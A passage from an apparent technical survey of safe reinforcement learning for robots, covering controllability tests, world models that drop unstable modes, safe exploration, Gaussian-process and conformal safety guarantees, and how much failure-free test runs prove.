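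A more serious problem is that the theorem's two conditions on the data contradict each other. Along one trajectory, the changes in L sum to its last value minus its first, so their average is never below −L_max/T. Since αD(x) is never negative, the full average can be as low as −ε only if T ≤ L_max/ε. But the theorem's length requirement implies T ≥ (L_max + αD_max)/ε, which is larger. No set of trajectories can satisfy both conditions, so the theorem as stated never certifies anything.

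Han and colleagues used trajectories of 250 steps, but with the experiment's settings (ε = 0.0001, α = 0.005 and D_max = 1,000), the length requirement is at least 150,000 steps per trajectory.

I doubt that a small correction would be enough. Over an infinitely long run, the rises and falls in L cancel out, so the average can be zero or less only if the average distance from the goal is exactly zero. Finite data cannot distinguish zero from a very small number. Yang, Littman and Carbin's result on temporal logic has a similar cause, because an arbitrarily small difference in the dynamics changes the answer there too.

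The learning algorithm may still be useful without the guarantee. It adjusts the policy to reduce the summed distance from the goal plus the value of L at the end of the trajectory, so a run that ends in a bad state is penalized even if it has not yet failed. In a simulated cart-pole task, the resulting policy brought the cart and pole to rest from the starting positions shown. REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method that uses only the summed distance, left the cart drifting and the pole oscillating.

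Both the cart-pole policies and the verified controllers receive the robot's full state. A policy that works from camera images may receive too little information about an unstable mode to correct it.

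## Controllability: keeping the ability to steer

A policy can correct an unstable mode only if its measurements reveal the mode and its actions affect it. For a linear system, a short calculation shows whether the actions can affect the mode.

### Kalman's rank test

Write the dynamics as x' = Ax + Bu. The matrix A describes how the state changes by itself, and B describes what the actions do to it. A robot that starts at zero is at Bu₀ after one step and at ABu₀ + Bu₁ after two. After n steps, where n is the number of state variables, it can be at any combination of the columns of

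C = [B, AB, A²B, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B].

Further steps add no new directions, because Aⁿ is a linear combination of lower powers of A. The system is therefore controllable exactly when C has rank n, so that its columns span the whole state space. The starting state makes no difference, because the system would move from x₀ to Aⁿx₀ in n steps without any actions, and the actions only have to supply the difference between that and the target.

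Take A = diag(2, 0.5), so that without any action the first coordinate doubles at each step and the second halves. If B = (0, 1), then AB = (0, 0.5), which points in the same direction as B, so C = [B, AB] has rank 1. The first coordinate doubles whatever the policy does, and a deviation of 0.01 becomes 10.24 after ten steps. Training cannot fix this, so the robot needs an additional motor that acts on the first coordinate.

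If B = (1, 1), then AB = (2, 0.5) and C has rank 2, so the system is controllable even though a single motor pushes both coordinates. Starting from zero, the actions 2/3 and then −1/3 take the state to (1, 0), and the actions −2/3 and then 4/3 take it to (0, 1).

Controllability is often more than a robot needs. With B = (1, 0), the motor cannot affect the second coordinate, so the system fails the rank test. But it is still stabilisable, because the second coordinate decays to zero on its own and the action u = −2x₁ removes any deviation in the first. Engineers test for stabilisability by checking each mode separately. The actions cannot affect a mode if its left eigenvector (a vector w with wA = λw) is orthogonal to B. The system is stabilisable if the actions can affect every mode with |λ| ≥ 1. Here the growing mode has w = (1, 0), which is orthogonal to B = (0, 1) but not to B = (1, 0)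 or B = (1, 1).

### How much effort each direction takes

The rank test gives only a yes or a no. A motor with B = (0.001, 1) passes it, although it barely affects the growing coordinate. The controllability Gramian over H steps,

W = BBᵀ + (AB)(AB)ᵀ + … + (Aᴴ⁻¹B)(Aᴴ⁻¹B)ᵀ,

gives the effort as well. If effort is the sum of the squared actions, the least effort that takes the system from zero to a state y in H steps is yᵀW⁻¹y. For B = (1, 1) and two steps, this is 0.56 for the state (1, 0) and 2.2 for (0, 1). With ten steps, it is 0.000003 and 0.75. The growing direction becomes very cheap because the system itself multiplies an early push by 512.

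A state that takes little effort to reach can take much more effort to correct. Without control, the state (1, 0) would grow to 1,024 in ten steps. Bringing it back to zero within those ten steps takes an effort of 3.0, and doing so in two steps takes 8.9. Bringing (0, 1) back to zero over ten steps takes an effort of less than a millionth. These figures don't account for the motor's limits. If u must stay between −1 and 1, the first coordinate can return to zero only from values between −1 and 1, just as the pendulum with a weak motor could recover only from small angles.

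When the actions contain small random errors, the resulting deviations in the state have a covariance proportional to the Gramian W. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) applies this to policies that learn by imitating an expert. The policy's mistakes enter the state through its actions, so they push the robot mainly in directions that actions can reach. Adding noise to the expert's motors during part of the demonstrations provides data on how the expert recovers in those directions. The paper proves that with this data, errors grow at most linearly with the length of the task, instead of exponentially, even if the system is not controllable. The proof assumes smooth dynamics and an expert that keeps the robot stable. An outside shove can still push the robot in a direction that its actions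 cannot reach, and it then recovers only if that direction is stable.

### Why nonlinear systems have no general test

In a linear system, the effects of successive actions add up and are the same in every state, so one matrix is enough to determine controllability for every starting state and sequence of actions. In a nonlinear system, the same action can have different effects in different states, and controllability depends on whether a set of nonlinear equations has a solution. There is no general method for determining this, and some versions of the problem are undecidable.

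Engineers can apply the rank test to a linear approximation around a resting state. If the approximation passes, the robot can steer between nearby states, but if it fails, the robot may still be controllable. For example, a wheeled robot that can drive forwards and backwards and turn on the spot fails the test because no action moves it sideways in the linear approximation. But if it turns left by 0.1 radians, drives forward one metre, turns back and reverses one metre, it ends up 10 centimetres to the left of where it started and half a centimetre behind.

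Hermann and Krener worked out in 1977 how to find the directions that such combinations of movements produce. Yang and colleagues, who developed the idea of datatic systems, list this and other tests from the 1970s. Each test gives a sufficient condition for controllability in certain kinds of system and needs an accurate mathematical model.

Most reinforcement learners have no such model, which helps explain why their designers assume controllability without checking it. Simulation also hides the problem. When a simulated robot falls over or gets stuck, the program puts it back at the start, so the robot can recover from every state during training.

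### A test that uses only recorded data

Yang and colleagues proposed a test that uses recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. These transitions almost never connect exactly into a path from one chosen state to another, so the test uses a weaker condition. A state is ε-controllable with respect to a target if some finite sequence of actions takes the system from that state to within a distance ε of the target.

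The test also has to cover the gaps between recorded states. It assumes that the dynamics have a Lipschitz constant L, which means that two states a distance r apart are at most Lr apart after the same action. Suppose the program has already certified every state within σ of some point z, and that a recorded transition leads from x to a state x' at a distance d < σ from z. Then every state within

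r = (σ − d)/L

of x can also reach the target. After the recorded action, such a state is at most Lr = σ − d from x', and therefore at most σ from z.

The search begins with the ball of radius ε around the target. In each round, it takes the largest ball it has not yet used, finds the recorded transitions that end inside that ball, and draws a new ball around the start of each one. It drops any ball that lies inside another and continues until no unused balls remain.

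The balls usually shrink as the search moves away from the target. One of the test systems, a mass on a spring, has a true L of 1.021. If the first ball has a radius of 0.05 and each transition misses the centre of the next ball by 0.01, the successive radii are 0.039, 0.029, 0.018 and 0.008. Another transition with the same miss would end outside the last ball, so the chain stops after four steps, or 0.4 seconds of motion. With misses of 0.001, it lasts 34 steps. For A = diag(2, 0.5), where L = 2, it lasts only five steps with misses of 0.001.

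The misses are zero within a single continuous recording because each transition starts exactly where the previous one ended. But the program needs dense data to combine different recordings. Covering the range from −1 to 1 in each state variable with points 0.1 apart takes about 400 points for two variables and about 4 quadrillion for the twelve that describe a quadrotor in three dimensions.

Yang and colleagues tried the test on three systems with two state variables each, using 5,000 transitions per system. For the mass on a spring, with rest as the target and ε = 0.05, the test certified almost every recorded state. It did the same after they removed the control force, because friction brings the mass to rest from every state without any steering. Hardly any state could reach the other targets, so a good result is evidence of controllability only if the test covers many targets.

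The certificate is a proof only if the Lipschitz constant L is at least as large as the true constant, but the program estimates L from the same data by taking the smallest constants that fit. For the mass on a spring, the estimate was 0.98, which is too low. Yang and colleagues regard the error as acceptable, but it changes the result qualitatively. When a ball of radius 0.05 is traced back 33 steps along one recording, it should shrink to about 0.025, but the estimate lets it grow to 0.097.

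A faster version of the search keeps every radius at ε by assuming that neighbouring states can always reach each other. That assumption is part of what the test is meant to establish, and it can fail. With A = diag(2, 0.5) and B = (0, 1), a state whose first coordinate is 0.010 can never reach one whose first coordinate is 0.011, because that coordinate doubles at every step regardless of the input.

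### Making a learned model more controllable

Some learners build a model of the robot and plan with it, but this model may be less controllable than the robot itself. *Controllability-Constrained Deep Network Models for Enhanced Control of Dynamical Systems* (Sharma, Makarenko and colleagues, 2023) uses a model that learns from images. An encoder compresses each image into a few numbers, called the latent state. A second network predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action, and a decoder turns the prediction back into an image. Training reduces the difference between predicted and actual images, but a small difference does not guarantee that the latent dynamics are controllable.

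Their method linearizes the latent dynamics at each training state, calculates the Gramian W of the linearized system, and subtracts β log det W from the training loss. The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues of W, so it is small when some direction is very hard to reach. On a simulated pendulum, a planner using the model had about 9% lower control cost with β ≈ 0.5 than with β = 0. At larger values of β, the cost rose again because the model's predictions got worse. On the cart-pole, β = 0.005 also lowered the cost, though the paper doesn't give the size of the improvement.

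The determinant depends on the scale of the latent state as well as on controllability. If training multiplies both of the pendulum's latent numbers by 10, the determinant rises by a factor of 10,000, while the model's predicted images can stay the same. The added term also favours a controllable model even if the robot is not controllable. If a motor had failed, the term would push the model towards representing control that the robot no longer has.

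*Controllable Flow Matching for Online Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) uses the Gramian to help train a network that generates artificial trajectories. Here the Gramian measures how easily the generator can turn random noise into a trajectory, so it is even less related to the robot.

### World models that lose the unstable mode

A learned model can also predict perfectly and still be useless for keeping a robot upright. Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026) proved this for the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) in *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models*. A JEPA has an encoder and a predictor but no decoder, so training compares the predicted latent state with the encoding of the next observation. The easiest way to make these agree would be to give every observation the same latent state, so training also includes a regulariser,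 a term that spreads the latent states out in a bell curve.

An encoder can reach the lowest possible training loss and still drop an unstable coordinate. In the controllable system with A = diag(2, 0.5) and B = (1, 1), suppose the encoder keeps only the second coordinate, so that z = x₂, and drops the first, which doubles at each step without control. Then z' = 0.5z + u, so the predictor can be exactly right at every step. If x₂ is Gaussian in the training data, rescaling z satisfies the regulariser too.

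If the system starts at (0.01, 0), the latent state is zero, so a controller that aims for z = 0 does nothing, and after ten steps the first coordinate is 10.24. A start at (−0.01, 0) gives the same latent state, so any controller that uses only the latent state takes the same action from both starts, which leads to the same next latent state, and this repeats at every step. The gap between the two systems grows from 0.02 to 20.48 in ten steps whatever the actions are, so no such controller can bring both of them back to zero.

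Toso and colleagues use this argument to prove that a controller that receives only the latent state can stabilise a stabilisable linear system if and only if every mode the encoder hides decays without control. This property, called detectability, is the counterpart for measurements of stabilisability, which concerns actions.

The theorem shows that training can produce a bad encoder, but not that it will. In the example, an encoder that keeps only the first coordinate predicts just as well. The outcome depends heavily on the data. Data from a robot with a good policy contain few large deviations in the unstable direction, because the policy corrects them early. Toso and colleagues imitated this in a test with two state variables, where the starting states were 30 times as spread out along the shrinking direction as along the growing one. The model learned a direction that was poorly aligned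 with the growing one, and the resulting controller failed.

Their remedy is to make another network reconstruct all the actions in a window of H steps from the latent states at the window's beginning and end. In the example, if a two-step window starts at zero and the actions are 2 and −1, the second coordinate ends at zero (0.5 × 2 − 1), as it would have if the robot had done nothing, but the first ends at 3. An encoder that keeps only the second coordinate produces the same latent states in both cases, so no network could tell these actions from doing nothing. For reconstruction to be possible, the encoder has to keep the first coordinate as well. A one-step window would not reveal the problem, because the second coordinate alone gives the action exactly, as u = z' − 0.5z.

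Toso and colleagues prove that if the actions in the data vary enough and the reconstruction is exact, the encoder keeps every direction that actions can reach within H steps. But for a controllable system with one motor, the directions reachable in fewer than n steps include no unstable mode. With n steps, exact reconstruction forces the encoder to keep the entire state, which leaves no room for compression. In practice, Toso and colleagues use approximate reconstruction, which they argue should still favour the unstable modes because actions have by far the largest effect in those directions over long windows.

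The experiments tested the method on a simulated cart-pole and a simulated two-legged walker. The table compares planning in the exact simulator with planning in three learned models. The linear controller comes from a linear approximation of the model around the upright position, while the planner tries many action sequences in the model and replans after every step. The cart-pole columns give success rates over ten trials, and the last column gives the average distance the walker covered.

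| Model | Cart-pole: linear controller (%) | Cart-pole: planner (%) | Walker: distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact simulator | 100 | 100 | 14.43 |
| One-step prediction and regulariser | 0 | 100 | 0.06 |
| Multi-step prediction and regulariser | 0 | 100 | 0.66 |
| One-step prediction and action reconstruction | 100 | 100 | 9.15 |

The planner balanced the pole every time with the standard models, which no controller could have done if the encoder had hidden the falling motion. These models must have kept the information but learned poor dynamics close to upright, as Toso and colleagues partly acknowledge. This suggests that the linear controller improved from 0 to 100% because the dynamics were learned better, so its improvement does not directly confirm the theory. The walker gives better evidence that action reconstruction matters for control, because the planner failed there without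 it.

The encoders in these experiments received direct measurements of the robot's state alongside the images. When Toso and colleagues removed those measurements from cart-pole models built on iBOT, a pretrained image encoder, every controller failed. The choice of pretrained encoder also mattered, because training on top of a frozen encoder cannot restore information the encoder has discarded. With action reconstruction and the measurements, one model built on iBOT gave a linear controller that always succeeded, but no model built on another encoder, DINOv2, gave one that worked. DINOv2 magnified small movements of the cart-pole more than twentyfold, which made it hard for the predictor to represent the upright position as a resting state.

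*Learning Stabilizing Latent Feedback Controllers via Multi-Step Backward Losses* (Lutkus, Lindemann and Tu, 2026) solves the same problem by bringing back the decoder. The model has to reconstruct the robot's full state at every step of a long prediction. The error grows over the prediction if the encoder leaves out an unstable mode, but shrinks if the missing mode is one that dies away. For A = diag(2, 0.5), a start at (1, 1) and no input, an encoder that leaves out the second coordinate has a total squared error of about 1.3 over ten steps, while one that leaves out the first has an error of about 1.4 million.

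For linear systems, a long enough prediction of this kind provably leads to a controller that stabilises the real system. The latent state needs roughly as many dimensions as there are modes that do not die away, so the guarantee allows compression. Predicting only latent states gives no such guarantee, however long the prediction.

Lutkus and colleagues also simulated a flexible arm with 20 sections, 40 state variables and one unstable mode. With the reconstruction loss, the controller brought the arm upright from a starting position where some sections leaned by up to 122 degrees. With latent prediction alone, the arm hit the ground within half a second. Their encoder received the arm's full state, so the result doesn't show that the method would work from images.

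### Exploring only where return is possible

A robot that can steer well on open ground may still enter a place it cannot leave. Suppose a rover can drive down a slope of 25 degrees but can climb only 20. If it drives into a crater with 25-degree sides, it can stay on the crater floor indefinitely without harm, so the floor is in the viable set, but the rover can never explore outside the crater. Keeping a way back is therefore a stricter requirement than avoiding failure. It is also one of the modal tasks that no single ordinary reward can express in every environment, so researchers have built it into how the robot explores.

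Moldovan and Abbeel pointed out in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) that exploration algorithms with strong guarantees usually assume an ergodic environment, in which some policy leads from any state to any other. Ergodicity in this sense is the MDP counterpart of controllability. It lets a learner head for the states it has visited least, since it can always come back. Moldovan and Abbeel observed that most physical systems would break long before such a learner had explored much.

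"Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes" restricts the learner to policies that keep the probability of being able to return to the starting state above a chosen threshold, given what it has learned so far about the dynamics. Optimizing over all such policies is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in all cases. The paper's algorithm therefore searches a smaller set of policies that are guaranteed to meet the condition. In experiments that included a map of Martian terrain, it explored better than standard methods.

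*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) considers a robot whose movements are predictable but whose surroundings may be dangerous. A rover might measure the slope where it stands and estimate the slopes nearby with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a margin of error with each prediction. The rover enters a new place only if it is highly confident that the place is safe, that a safe route leads there, and that a safe route leads back to places already known to be safe. Each measurement can show that more places meet these conditions. The paper proves that, with high probability, the robot never enters an unsafe state and eventually explores everything it can safely reach and leave, up to a chosen accuracy. The proof assumes a finite number of states and a safety measure that varies smoothly enough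 for the Gaussian process to predict.

Some tasks are irreversible by nature. A kitchen robot cannot put a sliced loaf back together, and a rover cannot undo the wear on its wheels. The designer therefore has to decide which parts of the state must be recoverable. For the rover, its position might need to be recoverable but not the condition of its wheels.

A robot can also learn to return to its starting states. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) trains a reset policy for this alongside the task policy. The reset policy's critic estimates how well a return would go after each action the task policy proposes. If the estimate is too low, the reset policy takes over. In the experiments, this greatly reduced the number of times a person had to reset the robot.

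The arrangement resembles a safety filter with a learned backup policy, but it relies on the critic's estimate instead of simulating the robot's way back. The critic learns which states the robot cannot return from partly through failed attempts to get back, and after each failure someone has to reset the robot by hand.

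## Guarantees when the dynamics are unknown

Most of the proofs so far assume that engineers know the robot's equations of motion. A proof needs a model of the robot, or at least a bound on the model's error, but engineers turn to learning because their model is poor. The data that would improve the model may come from states in which the robot would crash. If all of this is true, engineers cannot get guarantees for the robots that most need them.

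*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calls safety without prior knowledge ill-posed, because nobody can certify any policy without assumptions about the dynamics. Suppose a cart has braked a thousand times at speeds up to 2 m/s, always decelerating at 4 m/s². The data alone don't rule out that its brakes fail at 2.1 m/s. But the assumption can be much weaker than a full set of equations. For the cart, it is enough to assume that the brakes always provide a deceleration of at least 3 m/s².

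Engineers sometimes lack a good model, but they usually have some model and need to know how wrong it is. El Mabsout notes that modelling remains an open problem for many complex systems. But Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) point out in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* that most models are accurate near the resting state and get worse further away. Engineers also use reinforcement learning on robots they can simulate well, because they cannot work out a good policy by hand.

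A robot can learn about a potentially dangerous state without visiting it if the dynamics vary smoothly. Braking at 1.9 m/s provides evidence about braking at 2 m/s, so the robot can gradually extend the region where it can predict the dynamics by collecting data inside that region. This fails where the dynamics change abruptly, as when a tyre starts to skid.

### Assuming a bound on the error

Robust methods write the dynamics as x' = f̂(x, u) + w, where f̂ is the model and w is an unknown error of size at most W. They treat w as if an adversary chose it, as Hamilton–Jacobi reachability does with gusts. A policy that is safe against every permitted w is safe on the real robot, provided that the model's true error never exceeds W. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) describes the sim-to-real gap this way, with a known bound on the simulator's error for each state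 and action.

Small errors can add up over many steps. If each step adds an error of 0.001 and existing deviations grow by 2% per step, the total deviation reaches 0.085 after 50 steps and about 1,000 after 500. If feedback instead shrinks deviations by 10% per step, the total never exceeds 0.01. A useful long-term guarantee therefore needs a stabilising controller as well as a small W.

Data cannot determine W without further assumptions, because the largest error in a thousand measurements may not be the largest possible. Allowing for every outlier can also make the controller too cautious. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues instead accepted a weaker guarantee for their drone filter.

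### Expanding a certified region with a Gaussian process

A single bound also ignores the fact that a model is better in some places than in others. A Gaussian process estimates an unknown function from measurements and gives a standard deviation σ(z) for its prediction at each state-action pair z. The designer chooses a kernel k(z, z'), which describes how closely the function's values at two points are related. After one measurement at z₁, with noise of variance s²,

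σ²(z) = k(z, z) − k(z, z₁)² / (k(z₁, z₁) + s²).

Suppose k is e^(−r²/2), where r is the distance between the two points, and s is 0.1. Before the measurement, the standard deviation is 1 everywhere. Afterwards it is 0.10 at the measured point, 0.48 at a distance of 0.5, and 0.99 at a distance of 2.

Berkenkamp and colleagues use a Gaussian process to learn the error of a rough physical model. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true dynamics lie within βσ of the prediction for all states and actions, throughout learning. The multiplier β depends on a bound B on how large and how irregular the model's error can be. The designer must know B in advance, so the method replaces an assumption about the error's size with one about its size and smoothness together.

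The method also needs a Lyapunov function V and an initial policy that stabilises the robot in a small region around its goal. It then repeats four steps:

1. For each state on a grid, calculate the highest value that V could have after the next step, given the uncertainty.
2. Adjust the policy, and find the largest c for which this worst case is below the present V by a fixed margin at every grid point with V ≤ c.
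3. Among the actions that are certain (to the chosen confidence) to keep the robot in the region V ≤ c, try the one whose result is most uncertain.
4. Add the measurement to the Gaussian process.

The margin in step 2 accounts for the states between grid points. It equals Lτ, where τ is the greatest distance from any state to its nearest grid point and L bounds how fast the one-step change in V can vary with the state. If L is 3 and V falls by 0.03 per step, τ must be below 0.01. Covering the range from −1 to 1 in each variable then takes about 40,000 points for two state variables and 10³⁷ for twelve.

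Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the robot never leaves the region of attraction and eventually explores all that it safely can, up to a chosen accuracy. The proof assumes that the robot can reach any state the algorithm selects to measure within the region, which is a form of controllability.

They tested the method on a simulated pendulum with a weak motor. Their initial model had too little mass and no friction. After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown considerably and still lay inside the true region of attraction, and the pendulum never fell. However, they set β to 2 because the theoretical value was too conservative. With this value, the bound is likely to hold at each state separately, but not at all states at once, so the theorem doesn't cover the experiment.

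### What has replaced it for larger systems

The Gaussian process, like the grid, is an obstacle to larger systems. Its exact computation grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so one minute of data at 50 measurements a second takes 216,000 times as much computation as the pendulum's 50 points. *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026) uses an approximation that needs less computation and still has error bounds. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) replaces the Gaussian process with an estimator that needs a constant amount of computation per update.

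Other recent methods drop the grid and certify a policy's expected cost instead of a region of states. Wendl and colleagues start from a cautious fallback policy, which may come from a simulator or recorded data. At each step, their program adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the fallback policy took over after the next action. With a budget of 10 and a cost so far of 4, the learner may act if the estimate is 5, but the fallback policy takes over if it is 7.

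The estimate is pessimistic because it adds λσ to the cost of every step, and the proof requires a very large λ. With γ = 0.99, four state variables, a maximum cost of 1 per step, β = 2 and noise of 0.1, λ is 5,940. A model uncertainty of 0.001 at every step would then add 594 to the estimate, although no policy can have a true discounted cost above 100. With these numbers, the fallback policy would stay in control until the model was almost exact.

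Vignola and colleagues instead draw many possible versions of the dynamics at random and require the policy to stay within budget in every one. If at least one version is close enough to the real robot, the real cost is within budget too. The number of versions that guarantees this grows exponentially with the number of state variables. If B is 1 and a random draw has a 5% chance per variable of staying within the required tolerance of its average, the bound for 95% confidence is 3.5 million versions with four state variables and 5 × 10¹⁸ with twelve. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be large and report that far fewer versions are enough in practice.

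They also tested the idea on a real remote-controlled race car driving around a stack of tyres. The policy received 45 numbers as input, 60 times a second. They replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble, a group of neural networks trained separately on the same task, and used recorded drives to produce a starting policy. In three training runs, the car improved on this policy and stayed within its cost limit throughout. When the constraint applied only to the ensemble's average prediction, the car had collisions with higher cost during training. The theoretical guarantee still concerns expected cost, so it has the same weaknesses as any cost budget, and the proof does not cover the ensemble.

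### Limiting exploration to where the model is reliable

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht et al., 2026) proposes Dyna-SAuR, a method that uses a learned model's uncertainty to train a safety filter. The model consists of seven networks that predict the robot's next state, and the method treats it as reliable where their predictions agree closely. The filter is trained inside this model, where entering an unreliable area counts as a failure, just like a fall. The filter therefore keeps the robot away from danger and from areas where the model cannot predict danger.

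A task policy then trains with this filter, both in the model and on the real system. After 40,000 real steps, the program retrains the model on the new data. This enlarges the reliable area, so the next filter can be less restrictive.

Eisele and colleagues tested the method in simulation only, with ten training runs per task. One task was a cart-pole with four state variables that had to travel almost to the end of its track. The other was a two-legged walker with 17 state variables and six motors. On the cart-pole, each training run had at most one failure. On both tasks, the method had at least a hundred times fewer failures than the three comparison methods, which included PPO with a Lagrange multiplier. Its reward was the highest among the safe methods on the cart-pole and about the same as that of PPO with a multiplier on the walker.

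These counts exclude the initial data, which Eisele and colleagues collected without safety constraints. The cart-pole needed 30,000 steps and the walker 4 million, or 22 hours at 50 commands a second. They generated the walker's data with a partly trained policy that could already step and balance. Someone with a real walking robot would have to collect these data without breaking the robot, so the method leaves much of the problem of dangerous data unsolved.

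The method also has no proof that the error is small when the networks closely agree, since networks trained on the same data can be wrong in the same way. Eisele and colleagues checked this on two slices of the cart-pole's state space, where every prediction that the program classified as reliable had an error below 0.01. They did not report the same check for the walker, whose reliable area also grew less.

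### Turning prediction errors into a probability

Conformal prediction bounds a model's prediction error without assuming smooth dynamics. Suppose an engineer records 99 runs that were not used to train the model and notes the largest prediction error in each. If the next run happens under the same conditions, its largest error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. There is therefore at least a 90% probability that it is no larger than the 90th smallest recorded error.

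This reasoning assumes that the runs are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent runs of one policy under fixed conditions are exchangeable. Successive steps within a run generally are not, so each whole run counts as one data point.

Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, combine this with forward reachability. They train a model, predict the robot's path from a starting state, and draw a region around each predicted state whose size comes from the recorded errors. If no region touches the failure set, the start passes. With 1,000 calibration runs and 2,000 further starts, they calculate a lower bound on the probability of safety:

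(p − √(ln(2/δ) / 2N)) (1 − α)(1 − δ),

where p is the fraction of the N starts that pass, α = 0.1 is the chance that a run leaves its regions, and δ = 0.05 allows for the limited number of starts. Even if every start passes, the result is only 83%.

The formula also assumes that the 90% coverage holds for every start, but conformal prediction guarantees it only on average. Subtracting α from the fraction of starts that pass, instead of multiplying that fraction by 1 − α, avoids this assumption and changes the result little when most starts pass.

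Ma and colleagues tested the method on seven simulated tasks, from a lane-following car with three state variables to a navigation task with 72. For the cart-pole, they could guarantee safety with high probability for at least 50 steps, or 2.5 seconds, while none of the five earlier methods had a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps. In some quadrotor tasks, earlier methods had equally long guarantees, but only because the drone had learned to stay in place.

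Changing the policy breaks exchangeability between the calibration runs and new runs. Suppose the model predicts badly in a narrow corridor that only 1% of the calibration runs enter. If further training produces a policy that always uses the corridor, a bound that covered 90% of the old runs may cover none of the new ones. The simplest remedy is to recalibrate on new runs recorded after training ends, but that gives no guarantee during training.

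Another remedy gives more weight to old runs that resemble the new ones. Only ten of the 1,000 old runs entered the corridor. If the new policy enters it in 10% of runs, each of those ten runs counts about ten times as much, but ten runs are still little evidence. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) uses such weights, assumes an initial safe policy, and reports that the weights are hard to calculate when there are many variables.

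*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) instead limits how far each update can shift the distribution of runs. If an update changes the probability of any event by at most three percentage points, a 90% guarantee falls to 87% at worst. Ten such updates without new data would reduce the guarantee from 90% to 60%. Pedestrians complicate this further because they react to the robot. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) calls this a "chicken-and-egg" problem, since a new policy changes their behaviour, which then requires another change to the policy.

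### Training in simulation with randomised physics

For most walking robots, engineers take a more practical approach. They train the policy in a simulator that randomly changes the masses, friction, motor strengths and delays for each run, and often adds random pushes. They then test the policy on the real robot. They hope that a policy that works across these variations will also work on the real robot, even though no simulated version matches it exactly.

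Suppose the deceleration from the cart's brakes varies between 3 and 5 m/s² from run to run. A policy that receives only the current distance and speed must allow for the weakest brakes or crash in some runs. If the policy also receives the last few states and actions, it can estimate the brakes' strength once it starts to use them, and approach the wall faster when they are strong.

Unlike a robust method, this training usually maximises the average reward over the random draws, so the policy may still crash under rare combinations of the drawn values. It also covers only the kinds of variation that engineers included. For example, varying brake strength does not prepare a policy for brakes that respond late.

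The case for this route is that robots trained this way walk outdoors, climb stairs and recover from shoves without any proof of stability. The humanoid in *CBF-RL* climbed outdoor staircases with no filter running. The full stability proofs by Li and colleagues covered systems with at most four state variables, so engineers would not have these robots if they had waited for a proof.

Good results in simulation don't always carry over to hardware. The multi-step safety network in *λ-Reachability* missed far more dangerous states on the real robot than in simulation. Evidence that a policy is safe therefore has to come largely from hardware tests.

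### How much a clean test record proves

If a robot fails with probability p in each run, the chance of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate consistent with n failure-free runs at 95% confidence. This limit is roughly 3/n. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, gives 13.9% for 20 runs and 5.8% for 50. For 1,000 runs, the limit is 0.3%.

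If each of those 1,000 runs lasts a minute, a failure rate of 0.3% would still mean about 1.4 failures in an eight-hour shift. Supporting a rate of one in a million would take 3 million runs without a failure, or nearly six years of continuous testing.

Failures increase the number of episodes needed to show that the failure rate is below a given limit. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates that about 45 episodes without a failure are enough to show, with 90% confidence, that the rate is below 5%. With one failure, 77 episodes are needed. If 4% of episodes fail, more than 800 are needed, because the evidence must then distinguish 4% from 5%.

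Even so, counting failures can support a stronger claim than a more elaborate method. If none of Ma and colleagues' 1,000 calibration runs failed, that alone would support a success rate of at least 99.7% with 95% confidence, whereas their formula can give at most 83%. The conformal regions have other uses, such as identifying which starts leave too little margin and training the policy to avoid them.

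All these figures assume independent runs under the conditions in which the robot will be used. *Physical AI* warns that a shared setup or operator can make robot trials correlated. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, notes that a claim about unfamiliar objects depends on the number of objects tested, not the number of attempts. Similarly, a thousand clean runs on one floor are evidence only about that floor. Clean runs on 20 randomly chosen floors support only the 13.9% limit for the share of floors on which the robot falls, however many runs it makes on each.

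Simulation can reduce the number of hardware tests. An engineer can run the same trials in simulation and on hardware, measure the average difference, and use it to correct the result of many more simulated runs. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, this saves up to a quarter of the hardware trials if the paired results are strongly correlated, and none if the correlation is near zero.

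### When the robot or its surroundings change

Test records and learned models describe past dynamics, which change as brakes wear, batteries age and floors get wet. Robust bounds still hold if the change stays within W. The Gaussian-process methods are more vulnerable to change because Berkenkamp and colleagues and Vignola and colleagues keep only predictions consistent with every earlier confidence interval. If the cart's brakes weaken from 4 to 3 m/s², the old intervals may exclude the correct value, and more old data narrow the intervals around the wrong one. Conformal bounds have a similar problem. *When Environments Shift* (2026) cites changes in traffic density and visibility as reasons engineers cannot simply reuse calibration data.

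Letting the robot keep learning creates a different problem, because a network that adapts to new conditions may forget how to behave in the old ones. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simulated running and crawling robots that had to stay below a speed limit while losing or regaining a limb every million steps. In a third test, a robot arm had to perform a series of tasks without tipping over a coffee mug.

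Existing methods generally failed to both respect the safety limits and retain what they had learned earlier. Coursey and colleagues partly resolved this conflict by penalising changes to the network weights that had mattered most in earlier conditions. Their tests were easier than real use because the learner was told when conditions changed and the safety limits applied only on average. A robot in use may get no warning that its brakes have weakened until it stops too late.

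## Where the constraints come from

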